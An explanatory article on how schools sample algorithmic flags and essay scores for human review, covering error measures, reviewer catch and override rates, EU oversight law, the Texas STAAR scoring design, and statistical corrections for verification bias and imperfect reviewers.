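# Human review of flagged algorithmic decisions in schools: how cases are sampled and what reviewers catch

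## What is human review of flagged algorithmic decisions?

In human review of flagged algorithmic decisions, a computer model sorts or scores cases, and a person checks some of the results and can change them. In schools, the cases are students or pieces of student work. The reviewer is usually a teacher, but can also be a counsellor, paid scorer or academic-integrity officer. Legislators tend to call this "human oversight", and engineers call it having a "human in the loop".

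Schools use human review of algorithmic decisions in three main settings. Early-warning systems use records such as attendance, marks and logins to estimate which students are likely to fail or drop out. Automated essay scoring systems mark written answers; Texas scores essays in its state tests this way and sends a share of them to people. Misconduct flags identify suspect work or behaviour, for instance when exam-monitoring software registers that a student keeps looking away from the screen, or when a detector rates an essay as probably machine-written.

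### From score to decision

An early-warning system uses a student's attendance, marks and activity on the school's learning platform to estimate her chance of failing the year. Its model, which developers fitted to the records of earlier students, outputs this estimate as a number between 0 and 1. Someone at the school or the vendor chooses a threshold, say 0.50, and the system flags every student above it as "at risk". A student who scores 0.62 is therefore flagged, and her flag goes into a queue. Where staff are short of time, teachers see only part of the queue, and someone must decide which part.

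The teacher who opens this case sees the flag and perhaps the score and the data behind it. She may also know something that isn't in the data, for example that the student missed three weeks after an operation and has since caught up. She can confirm the label or change it to "not at risk", and the school then offers help or leaves the student alone.

Every threshold misclassifies some students. Lowering it flags more of the students who need help, but it also flags more who do not and lengthens the review queue.

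Essay scoring works slightly differently, because every essay gets a label (its score) and the flag marks only the scores that need a second look, for example because the model's confidence in them is low. The stakes also vary by use. A wrong early-warning flag may lead to an unnecessary meeting with a counsellor, but a student wrongly flagged for misconduct may lose a grade or even her place at the school.

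### Counting the model's errors

In a hypothetical school district of 10,000 students, 1,000 are at risk. A model flags 1,500 students, and 750 of those flags are correct.

| | Truly at risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 750 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 8,250 | 8,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a case the model flagged but should not have, and there are 750 here. A false negative is a case the model should have flagged but did not, and there are 250. Precision is the share of flagged cases that deserved the flag, which is 750 out of 1,500, or 50%. Recall is the share of cases deserving a flag that the model flagged, which is 750 out of 1,000, or 75%.

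A teacher who reviews the queue will soon get a sense of precision, since about half of the files were flagged by mistake. She gets no sense of recall, because she doesn't see the files of the 8,500 unflagged students, which include the 250 who were missed, or roughly one in 34.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either figure. The model in this example classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 students correctly, which makes it 90% accurate, but a model that flagged nobody would also be 90% accurate.

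All of these figures can be calculated only if someone can tell which students are "truly" at risk. The judgement or outcome treated as the truth is called the reference standard. For an early-warning system it is usually what happened later, and for an essay it is usually the mark that expert scorers gave. Misconduct cases often lack a standard this firm, because a student may deny cheating and no one may be able to prove it either way. Later outcomes can also mislead, since a student who was at risk, got help because of the flag and then passed will look like a false positive.

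### Counting the reviewer's errors

Reviewers also make two kinds of error, so their performance needs two measures. The catch rate is the share of the model's wrong decisions sent to a reviewer that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate is the share of the model's right decisions sent to a reviewer that the reviewer changes. Schools and vendors more often have a simpler number, the override count, which is the number of times reviewers changed the model's decision for any reason.

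That count shows neither rate. Suppose that three teachers each review all 1,500 flags from the example, and that each of them removes 300.

| | Wrong flags removed | Right flags removed | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Precision afterwards | Recall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 300 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Teacher B | 150 | 150 | 20% | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Teacher C | 0 | 300 | 0% | 40% | 37.5% | 45% |

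All three teachers overrode the same number of flags, but Teacher A improved the list and Teacher C made it considerably worse. Teacher B's overrides were no better than random choices, so the remaining flags are no more reliable than before, and 150 students who needed help have lost it.

Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer. A teacher who cleared every flag unread would have a catch rate of 100%, but also a wrongful override rate of 100%. A low override count is ambiguous too, since the reviewer may be inattentive or the model may seldom be wrong. An override of an essay score may also replace one wrong score with another. If an essay deserves a 4 and the model gave it a 2, a reviewer who changes the mark to 1 has overridden a wrong score but left the student worse off. To calculate either rate, a school must know the right answer for at least some of the cases its reviewers see.

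Both rates also cover only the cases the reviewer sees. A teacher who reviewed all 1,500 flags without error would raise precision to 100%, but recall would stay at 75% because the 250 missed students were never in her queue.

### What the law requires of the reviewer

In Europe, two laws affect the teacher's role in this process. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision to fail or expel a student would plausibly qualify, but an invitation to a tutoring session might not. An obvious way to avoid the article is to have a person approve whatever the model produces. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*,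 quotes two regulators that tried to prevent this. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data-protection authorities, wrote that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the UK Information Commissioner's Office wrote that a decision does not escape Article 22 merely because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. Both also warned that if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often, the decision should count as solely automated. Teacher C would pass this test, which in effect counts how often reviewers override the algorithm.

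Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more detailed, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider (the company that supplies the system) must enable the reviewer to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. It must also enable the reviewer to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. The article generally requires two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification, but it has no such rule for education, so one teacher can review a decision alone.

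These are conditions for good review, and the article sets no minimum catch rate. It is still unsettled how strictly the authorities will read the word "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a school has a trained reviewer and an override button, but the reviewer may still catch no errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, the school, rather than the software company, controls a teacher's workload.

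Which school systems count as high-risk depends on their purpose. Annex III of the Act lists four uses in education: deciding admission or placement in an institution, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a student should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples, though the text is a consultation draft and not binding. If the Commission keeps to it, the three school uses fall on different sides of the line:

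- Essay scoring is high-risk when the mark counts towards a final evaluation, even if the system only proposes the grade.
- Software that watches for cheating during an exam is high-risk, but on the European Commission's examples a plagiarism check on homework is not. A detector of AI-written homework would probably go the same way, since it involves no monitoring of a test.
- Learning analytics platforms that track engagement and inform teachers are not high-risk. Many early-warning flags would seem to fit that description, in which case Article 14 would not cover them. A system that recommends which course level a student should enter is high-risk.

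A school or vendor cannot avoid the high-risk classification by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission states that human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose falls within the list of high-risk uses, and it treats oversight as a duty that follows from the classification. However, the Commission would exempt software that a proctor runs to confirm or deny a suspicion they already have about a student, on the ground that the software only improves a human activity already completed. The software's report may still influence what the proctor does next.

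Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, but the duties in Article 14 do not. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for the uses listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system on the market before the new date is covered only if its design changes significantly after it. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, which presumably includes many of the tools that state schools already run.

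### Can people do what the rules ask?

Green objects that such rules rely on an ability that nobody has shown people to have. He sorted 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms by their approach. Twenty restrict decisions made by "solely" automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that a human must keep discretion over the outcome. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none of them defines the word precisely. His survey included the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act rather than the adopted law, but Article 14 of the adopted law still relies on a person who can recognise a bad output and set it aside.

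Green then compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people are bad at judging the quality of an algorithm's output, discounting accurate recommendations and relying on inaccurate ones, and that their overrides typically make decisions worse. In the terms used above, he expects a low catch rate and a high wrongful override rate. One reason he gives is that an agency usually adopts a model because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. He argues that judging whether a prediction is sound is harder than making one.

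He also thinks ineffective review does harm of its own. Officials who believe a human will catch the errors may adopt a model they would otherwise have rejected, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line reviewer, who had little say in choosing or designing the system. Green advises officials to improve or stop using any algorithm they don't trust without frequent overrides. He thinks that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works and submit it to public review.

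The teacher in the example, however, could correct an error that statistical skill alone would not have revealed, because she knew about the operation and the model had no record of it. Green argues that people do not reliably weigh such knowledge against a machine's advice, because they over-rely on the advice and give extra weight to the factors the algorithm emphasises. Yet he cites an evaluation of a child-protection screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff did override many of the errors. Much of his evidence on reviewers also comes from courts, policing and laboratory tasks. Teachers may see a student daily for a year, which could make them better judges of a label, or more attached to their own prejudices about the student. An experiment with Greek teachers has tested this directly for algorithmic scores.

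Green himself says that how much human oversight could improve with better design and training is an open empirical question. In schools, studies need to measure how often teachers correct wrong labels and how many correct labels they overturn.

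## How are cases chosen for review?

Reviewing all 1,500 flags in the hypothetical district would take 250 hours at ten minutes a file. Many schools will review only some of their flags, and how they choose those cases largely determines what the review can achieve.

To estimate how often the model is wrong, a school needs a random sample, so that the reviewed cases resemble the ones reviewers won't see. If the school instead wants to correct as many wrong decisions as it can in the time available, reviewers need the cases most likely to be wrong. The error rate among those cases will overstate how often the model is wrong overall.

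### Random samples

In a simple random sample, every flag has the same chance of review. A district that can review 150 of its 1,500 flags numbers them all and picks 150 with a random number generator, which gives each flag a one in ten chance. The share of reviewed flags that prove right is then a fair estimate of the model's precision. Reviewing the first 150 flags on the list would be easier, but they could differ from the rest if the software sorted the list by school or score.

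A simple random sample can include very few cases from small groups. If one school accounts for 60 of the flags, a sample of 150 will contain about six of them, too few to show whether the model works badly there. A stratified sample avoids this by dividing the flags into groups (strata), such as schools or groups of students, and sampling each separately. The district could take 30 flags from the small school and 120 from the others. Stratified sampling is better when staff suspect that the model treats some students differently, such as those still learning the language of instruction.

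Neither design includes the students whom the model failed to flag. A random sample of all decisions does, but it contains few flagged or missed students. Of 150 students drawn from the district's 10,000, only 22 or 23 would be flagged, and about four would be among the 250 whom the model missed. A district that cares about both kinds of error will usually do better to sample flagged and unflagged students as separate strata, choosing how many to review from each.

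### How many flags to review

The number depends on how close an estimate the school wants. Let *N* be the number of flags, *p* the precision the school expects, *e* the margin of error it will accept, and *z* a constant that is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a very large pool of flags, the sample needed is

*n*₀ = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

A sample that takes in a good part of the pool leaves less unknown, so a smaller one will do. The finite-population correction allows for this:

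*n* = *n*₀ / (1 + (*n*₀ − 1) / *N*)

If precision is near 50% and the district wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, *n*₀ is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 384. With 1,500 flags, the finite population correction divides this by about 1.255, so the district needs to review 306 of them.

The same reasoning gives the margin for a sample the district can already afford:

*e* = *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) )

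With a sample of 150 flags, the margin of error is about 7.6 points either way. If 75 of them prove correct, the model's precision is probably between 42% and 58%. That range is narrow enough to reject a vendor's claim of 80%, but not to distinguish a precision of 45% from one of 55%.

Separate estimates for each school require far more reviews. If the 1,500 flags come from ten schools with 150 each, and the district wants to estimate every school's precision to within 5 points, it must review about 108 flags at each school, or 1,080 altogether. The margin also accounts only for sampling error. If the teachers who review the files misjudge a tenth of them, a larger sample will not correct those mistakes.

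### Weighting an uneven sample

A stratified sample usually gives some cases a better chance of selection than others, so the results need weighting. Each reviewed case counts as one divided by its chance of selection, which is the number of cases it represents.

Suppose 1,250 of the district's flags come from general schools and 250 from vocational schools, and teachers review 50 from each group.

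| | Flags | Reviewed | Chance of review | Weight | Right among reviewed | Estimated right flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General schools | 1,250 | 50 | 1 in 25 | 25 | 22 | 550 |
| Vocational schools | 250 | 50 | 1 in 5 | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 1,500 | 100 | | | 62 | 750 |

The unweighted count of reviewed files gives a precision of 62%, while the weighted estimate is 750 out of 1,500, or 50%. The unweighted figure is too high because vocational schools, where the model does well, supplied half of the sample but only a sixth of the flags.

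*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) used the same correction to test how a language model sorts questions put to the British Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. For most topics, Yorke drew 60 questions per topic so that rare topics would be represented. Questions on government operations made up 17.4% of the full collection but only 5% of the sample, so she counted each of them about three and a half times when estimating how common the topics were.

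Weighting magnifies reviewers' errors, since one misjudged file from a general school moves the estimate by 25 flags. It also requires every case to have had a known, nonzero chance of review. If a rule excludes a group of cases from the sample, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

### Targeted selection

Low-confidence routing sends reviewers the cases where the model's confidence score is lowest. In an early-warning system with a threshold of 0.50, these are typically students who score close to 0.50. The method works well if most errors are close calls, but it misses errors where the model's confidence is high, which often come from information missing from the data. The student who had the operation scored 0.62 and might have reached a reviewer. A longer absence could have pushed her score to 0.95, and her flag would then have stood without review even though it was just as wrong.

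Rule-based routing selects cases with specified unusual features, regardless of the model's confidence. For example, a rule might select an essay full of words that were not in the scoring engine's training data, or a student whose attendance record is half empty. This method can catch errors the model made with high confidence, but only the kinds that someone foresaw when writing the rules.

### How Texas combines the rules

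Texas uses a mixture of these methods to score the written answers in its state tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). It introduced computer scoring in December 2023, after a redesign of the tests greatly increased the number of written answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) put the expected saving on human scorers at $15 million to $20 million a year. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the computer scores every answer to the English-language tests, and people then score at least 25% of them. People score all answers to the Spanish-language tests.

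The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers that spring's reading and writing tests, with 16 short-answer questions and eight essay questions and 9,690,388 responses in all. Cambium Assessment, which supplies the engine, ran the scoring with the testing company Pearson under the agency's direction. Each response went through four steps:

1. The engine gave an automatic zero to responses that met simple rules, such as an essay of eight words or fewer, or one that copied at least 80% of its text from the test itself. No person scored these.
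2. About 10% of the remaining responses went to human scorers at random.
3. Responses with unusual features went to expert scorers. One rule caught answers whose vocabulary had little in common with the answers on which Cambium had built the engine. Another caught essays with implausible scores, such as a very short essay that had earned points.
4. Responses with a confidence score below the 10th percentile went to human scorers.

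The confidence score comes from a second statistical model, which uses the engine's outputs to predict whether the engine's score would match the human one. Cambium fitted this model to responses that people had already scored. Many low-confidence responses are on the border between two score points.

The human scorers marked each response without seeing the engine's score, and their score became the student's result. A teacher with an early-warning flag, by contrast, approves or overturns it. Two people read every essay, and an expert stepped in if their scores differed by more than a point. A second person read a quarter of the short answers sent for human scoring, and an expert settled any difference. The agency's stated reason for hiding the engine's score is that the two scores have to be independent if one is to be used to check the other. Hiding it may also keep reviewers from relying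 on it.

The agency's counts, added up across all 24 questions, are as follows.

| Reason for human scoring | Short answers | Essays | Total | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 634,980 | 291,526 | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual features | 103,508 | 118,963 | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,056,934 | 531,613 | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| All human-scored | 1,795,422 | 942,102 | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |
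| Engine only | 4,672,391 | 2,280,473 | 6,952,864 | 71.8% |

The engine flagged 16.4% of responses for low confidence, although the cutoff was meant to select about 10%. The share was higher because two versions of the engine scored the responses. Before the tests, Cambium built a model for each question from earlier trial answers. A few days after testing closed, it rebuilt every model on answers from the live test and rescored all the responses. A response went to a person if either version ranked it in the lowest tenth for confidence. The total would have been about 10% if both versions had flagged the same responses, and about 20% if there had been no overlap.

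That doesn't explain everything, because the share for the grade 7 essay was 24.3%. Cambium had set the cutoffs on small sets of already scored answers, and presumably more of the live essays fell below them than it had intended. The agency has considered using only the rebuilt model for routing, but says it might then have to raise the confidence cutoff or enlarge the random draw to keep human scoring at 25%. Because the agency has committed to that share and adjusts its rules to meet it, the figure doesn't show how many responses need a human scorer.

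### What the random draw leaves out

The random draw is the part of the Texas design that can measure the engine's performance. It is also large enough to compare groups of students without stratifying. After responses with condition codes (marks for blank, off-topic or otherwise unusual answers) were removed, it held 917,312 responses, including 217,026 from students still learning English. But it excludes essays that automatically received a zero, because those had left the process a step earlier. They made up about a tenth of all essays and nearly a sixth of those in grade 3. Most of these zeros are probably right, since a five-word essay can hardly earn points, but the sample can't be used to check them, even with weighting.

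Experts gave zeros to 97–100% of the responses flagged by the vocabulary rule, and the agency suggests it might stop sending such responses for human review. The saving would be small, and about 3% of the grade 3 essays flagged by this rule, from about 56 students, had earned points for their ideas.

Cambium also used responses from the random sample to rebuild the engine. It took them from the first wave of students whose human scores were ready, and mainly chose responses on which two human readers had agreed. The selection was therefore not random, and the chosen responses are likely to be the easier ones. Cambium used 70% of them to fit the main models, 15% to combine the models and 15% to test the result, which makes this an easy test. The full random sample is also an imperfect test, because the engine had learned from about a fifth of the short answers in it, but it comes closer to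 the range of answers students wrote.

The agency also uses human scores from the random sample to detect problems while scoring is under way. It told The Austin Chronicle, in *Making the Grade*, that if an engine does not sufficiently replicate human scoring, the agency pauses the process, has the engine reprogrammed and rescores the affected responses.

### Selecting by what is at stake

Texas has since added a rule based on the student's result rather than the engine's confidence. Starting with the December 2025 tests, an essay is automatically rescored when the student's total is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). According to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, a state law, House Bill 8, requires people to rescore certain reading tests in this way from the 2027–28 school year, and the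 agency chose to start early.

The rule directs human review to essays where one point would change a student's classification, but only when the student has just missed a level. A student who has just reached a level, perhaps through an engine error, does not get a second reading. Score changes among these essays would be a poor guide to the engine's errors in general. So would changes among responses that districts choose to send back, as Dallas did with more than 5,000 tests. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported in September that people were still reviewing at least a quarter of the scores, in line with the older commitment.

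### Measuring agreement

The agency judges the engine mainly by two measures of agreement. Exact agreement is the percentage of responses to which two scorers give the same score. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't distinguish small disagreements from large ones, and it tends to be higher on questions with few possible scores.

Quadratic weighted kappa takes account of the size of each disagreement by squaring it, so that a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. It then compares the total with what chance would produce:

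κ = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

The expected gap is what we would get by pairing the two scorers' marks at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a person scores 100 short answers from 0 to 2 and gives 40 zeros, 20 ones and 40 twos. Two scoring engines each give as many zeros, ones and twos as the person did and match 80 of the person's scores. The first engine is off by one point on the other 20 answers, for an average squared gap of 0.2, and the second is off by two points, for a gap of 0.8. Pairing the scores at random would give a gap of 1.6. Kappa here is one minus the engine's gap divided by the random gap, so it is 0.88 for the first engine and 0.50 for the second, although both have 80% exact agreement.

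In Texas, the averages for the 16 short-answer questions were as follows.

| | Random sample | Low-confidence sample |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement, two people | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Exact agreement, engine and person | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Kappa, two people | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Kappa, engine and person | 0.86 | 0.61 |

In the random sample, the engine matched the human score slightly more often than two human readers matched each other. The comparison favours the engine a little, because it was compared with the final human score, which an expert had settled wherever the two readers differed. In the low-confidence sample, the engine's match rate was more than six points lower than the readers'.

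Pooling the two samples without weighting them would understate how often the engine agrees with human scorers. The agreement rate is 87% in the random sample of short answers but would be about 78% in the unweighted pool, because low-confidence answers outnumber randomly drawn ones by five to three.

Essays are harder to score consistently. Each essay receives one score for ideas and one for conventions such as grammar and spelling. The engine's ideas score, on a scale from 0 to 6, exactly matched the human score for 49% to 59% of essays in the random sample, depending on the grade, and for 33% to 50% in the low-confidence sample. The agency requires a kappa of at least 0.70 for both types of score. All 16 combinations of grade and score type met this requirement in the random sample, but only two did in the low-confidence sample.

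### Does a confidence score find the errors?

The agency takes the engine's poor results on low-confidence responses as a sign that the routing works, because it selects responses that are hard to score. A rough calculation from the averages partly supports this for short answers. Of every 100 short answers, the engine and a person would disagree on about 13. Low-confidence routing selected about 16 of the 100, including about 4.5 disagreements, roughly twice as many as a random draw of the same size would have contained. But it missed about two-thirds of the disagreements, and most of those were among answers the engine scored with more confidence, which only the random draw could select.

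The engine is also not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a human reader. People also agreed with one another less often on the low-confidence responses. For essays, exact agreement between two human readers was 12 points lower than in the random sample, compared with drops of 14 and 19 points for the engine's two component models. On the ideas score for the grade 7 essay, each component model matched a human reader about 57% of the time, while the two readers matched each other 53.5% of the time. Low confidence in an essay's score seems to arise largely because the essay itself is hard to score. Sending it to people is still reasonable, and two readers give a more consistent result than one, but the new score may be no more accurate than the engine's.

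Cambium fitted Texas's confidence score to human marks, but many newer tools use general-purpose language models that their developers did not train for the specific task. A user of such a tool may use the probability that the model assigns to its own answer as the confidence score. Yorke tested that approach with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. She had it sort 1,200 of the parliamentary questions by topic in eight configurations, which varied, for example, in whether the instructions included examples or asked the model to reason first. Human coders had already assigned the correct topics. In her hypothetical review process, any answer with a probability below 0.99 would go to a reviewer.

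All eight configurations were about equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%, but the share of answers flagged for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. In the standard configuration, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, compared with 69.6% overall. These figures imply that the flagged answers contained about two-thirds of the errors. When the model was instructed to reason step by step, the same rule flagged only 0.9% of answers, and accuracy among the rest was 68.7%, compared with 68.5% overall. Nearly all the errors would therefore have gone unreviewed.

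Yorke's procedure read the probability at one chosen point in the model's output. When the model reasons first, that point may come before the final answer, so the probability may not measure confidence in the answer at all. She therefore doesn't conclude that reasoning makes models overconfident. The study also covers only one task and one model, no reviewers took part, and the human coders' topics are open to dispute. The practical danger remains, because a school that bought such a tool would see only that few cases needed review and could easily take this for good news.

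The type of cutoff also affects reviewers' workload. Yorke's cutoff was a fixed probability, so the workload varied with the configuration. Texas uses a percentile, which keeps the workload roughly constant. However, a percentile cutoff sends about the same share of cases to people whether the model is working well or badly, so the length of the queue doesn't show whether the model has deteriorated.

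Another method is to run several versions of a model and send people the cases on which the versions disagree. In Yorke's experiment, eight configurations of a model disagreed on 291 of 1,199 questions. The standard configuration was 69.6% accurate on all the questions and 79.0% accurate on those where all eight agreed, so the disagreements did tend to fall on harder questions. But on 191 questions, all eight gave the same label and the human coders had given a different one. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and comparing the versions can't reveal the mistakes they share.

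The 37 British and EU policy documents that Yorke compared leave much of the design of review to the organisations concerned, so schools have little legal guidance on choosing among these methods. A school that relies on confidence scores can test them by also sending reviewers a small random sample of the cases in which the model was most confident. If errors are about as common in that sample as in the low-confidence cases, the scores are not helping reviewers find errors.

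## What can the reviewed sample say about the model's errors?

Reviewing flags can show a model's precision but not its recall, because the flagged files would look the same however many at-risk students the model missed. In the hypothetical district, 750 of the 1,500 flags are right. Recall is 100% if the model missed no at-risk students, 75% if it missed 250, and 25% if it missed 2,250.

### Looking for the missed students

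To learn how many students the model missed, someone has to open unflagged files. Suppose the teachers review a random 150 of the 8,500. About one in 34 of these students is at risk, so the sample would contain about four. Scaling up four in 150 gives an estimate of 227 missed students, which is close to the true 250. But the sample could easily have contained two or eight by chance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60 to 570 missed students. Recall could then be anywhere from 57% to 92%.

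Even if reviewers found no missed students in the sample, the model could still have missed some. When a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 150 files, that upper limit is about 2%, or 170 missed students.

A useful estimate takes far more work. To count the missed students to within 50 either way, teachers would have to review about 2,300 unflagged files, which would take 385 hours at ten minutes each. The district could save some of that time by sampling more heavily from students who scored just below the threshold, where most of the missed students probably are, and weighting the results. It would still need some files from the bottom of the scale to find students the model missed with high confidence.

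### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when a model's output affects which cases people check, and someone then calculates error rates as if the checked cases were typical. The term comes from medicine, where doctors often order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, only for patients whose screening test was positive.

Suppose the district's teachers review 150 flagged and 150 unflagged students, both drawn at random.

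| | Reviewed | At risk | Not at risk | Students per file | Estimated at risk | Estimated not at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 75 | 75 | 10 | 750 | 750 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 4 | 146 | 56.7 | 227 | 8,273 |
| Total | 300 | 79 | 221 | | 977 | 9,023 |

The teachers found 79 at-risk students, of whom the model had flagged 75. That would suggest a recall of 95%, but the true figure is 75%. The raw count underrepresents missed students because flagged students make up half of the reviewed files but only 15% of the district. It also understates how often the model correctly leaves students unflagged. The model had left 66% of the reviewed students who were not at risk unflagged, compared with 92% of such students in the district.

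The last two columns correct for this by weighting the files. Estimated recall is then 750 out of 977, or 77%. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction for medical tests in 1983. If *f* is the share of students the model flags, *p* the share of flagged students who are at risk, and *m* the share of unflagged students who are at risk, the Begg–Greenes estimate is

recall = *p* × *f* / (*p* × *f* + *m* × (1 − *f*))

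In the example, that is 0.50 × 0.15 / (0.50 × 0.15 + 0.0267 × 0.85), which again comes to 77%.

The correction assumes that the reviewed students in each row resemble the unreviewed ones. This assumption fails if teachers choose which unflagged students to review, since they will choose the ones they worry about. If 30 of 150 hand-picked students turned out to be at risk, the formula would give an estimate of 1,700 missed students and a recall of 31%. If the choice depended on something in the records, such as the student's school or score, the district can apply the formula separately to each school or score band and add up the results. It can't do this if teachers relied on unrecorded hunches. If nobody reviews any unflagged students, *m* is unknown and the district can't use the formula.

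### When reviewers make mistakes

The example so far assumes that the teachers judge every file correctly. Suppose instead that they have a catch rate of 60% and a wrongful override rate of 10%, and that they review all 1,500 flags. They overturn 450 of the 750 wrong flags and 75 of the 750 right ones, a total of 525, or 35% of all flags. A district that treats every upheld flag as right would estimate the model's precision at 65%, when it is actually 50%.

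Imperfect review can also make a good model look worse than it is. If only 5% of the flags were wrong, the same teachers would overturn 12.5% of them, mostly by mistake, and the model's precision would appear to be 87.5% when it was actually 95%.

If the district knows how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake, it can work back to the truth. Let *w* be the share of flags that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, *o* the wrongful override rate and *r* the share of flags the reviewers overturn. The overturned flags are the wrong ones that reviewers caught plus the right ones that they changed by mistake:

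*r* = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *o*

Solving for *w* gives

*w* = (*r* − *o*) / (*c* − *o*)

For the district, *w* is (0.35 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 0.50, so precision is 50%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Here a wrong flag corresponds to the disease, and the teacher's review to the test.

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs accurate values for *c* and *o*, which the district cannot get from the overturned flags. It has to measure both on cases whose right answer it already knows, such as seeded cases placed in the queue. If those cases are easier than real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high. A district that believed its teachers caught 80% of wrong flags would calculate a precision of 64%.

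The correction also doubles the margin of error, because it divides by 0.50. With a sample of 150 flags, the margin grows from about 7 points either way to more than 14. The uncertainty in *c* adds to this. If the district measured the catch rate on 50 wrong flags and got 60%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, which would put precision between 31% and 61%. The formula can't be used for reviewers like Teacher B in the earlier example, whose two rates were both 20%, because it would divide by zero.

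The problem is worse among unflagged students, because so few of them are at risk. With the same two rates, teachers who reviewed all 8,500 would recognise 150 of the 250 missed students and wrongly mark 825 others as at risk. The district would count 975 missed students, nearly four times the true number. The correction would recover the 250 if the teachers reviewed everyone, but it is of little use in a sample of 150. Teachers would mark about 17 students in such a sample as at risk on average, but if they happened to mark only 14, the formula would give a negative number of missed students.

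### What counts as the right answer

Measuring a reviewer's mistakes requires a reference standard, and a second opinion is often a weak one. Rhode Island uses the Massachusetts state tests, and the same company scores both states' answers together. According to the Rhode Island education department's *2025 RICAS Technical Report*, when two trained people independently scored the same short reading answers from 0 to 3, they gave the same score to 61% of answers in grade 3 and 57% in grade 4. On mathematics questions, they gave the same score 70% to 93% of the time, depending on the question. All the scorers had passed a qualifying test before they started.

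Readers' mistakes can distort an estimate of an engine's error rate. Suppose each reader gives the right score three times in four, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both readers would then be right on 56% of answers, which is close to the grade 4 result. Anyone who took one reader's scores as the truth would conclude that an engine that never made a mistake was wrong 25% of the time, because it would disagree with that reader on a quarter of the answers.

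Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies of essay scoring by language models and found that measures of agreement with human raters mostly fell between 0.30 and 0.80. A low figure may come from a poor model, inconsistent raters or both. Because the figures vary so widely, a vendor's agreement figure from one set of essays is a poor guide to how its product will do on another.

Adding more readers helps if they make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but not if they share the same ones. If every reader marks down essays that use a regional dialect, their average score will include that penalty, and so probably will the scores of an engine fitted to their marks. Agreement would be high, and reviewers would find nothing wrong. Xiao (2026), in *New Publication*, summarises a study with Richard Patz and Mark Wilson of scoring systems that combine people and machine learning.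 They found that systematic bias among raters, rather than random inconsistency in the machine's scores, was the main source of error in the estimates.

Whether a student eventually fails is a less reliable test of an early-warning flag than it seems, because the school acts on the flags and this changes who fails. Suppose the district helps all 1,500 flagged students, and the help prevents 30% of the 750 failures that would otherwise have occurred. Then 525 flagged students fail, and the model's measured precision is 35%, although it would have been 50% without the help. The more effective the help, the lower the measured precision. The outcomes also understate the reviewers' accuracy, because a teacher who rightly upheld the flags of the 225 students who passed because of the help would be recorded as wrong each time.

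Conversely, if teachers expect less of a flagged student and give her less attention, she may fail because of the flag, and her failure will make the flag look correct.

A district can partly avoid this by testing the model on records from years before it acted on any flags, as long as its students and courses haven't changed much since. If it has fewer tutoring places than flagged students, it can also assign the places by lottery. The failure rate among students who lose the lottery then shows how often flagged students fail without help.

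### A scoring fault in Massachusetts

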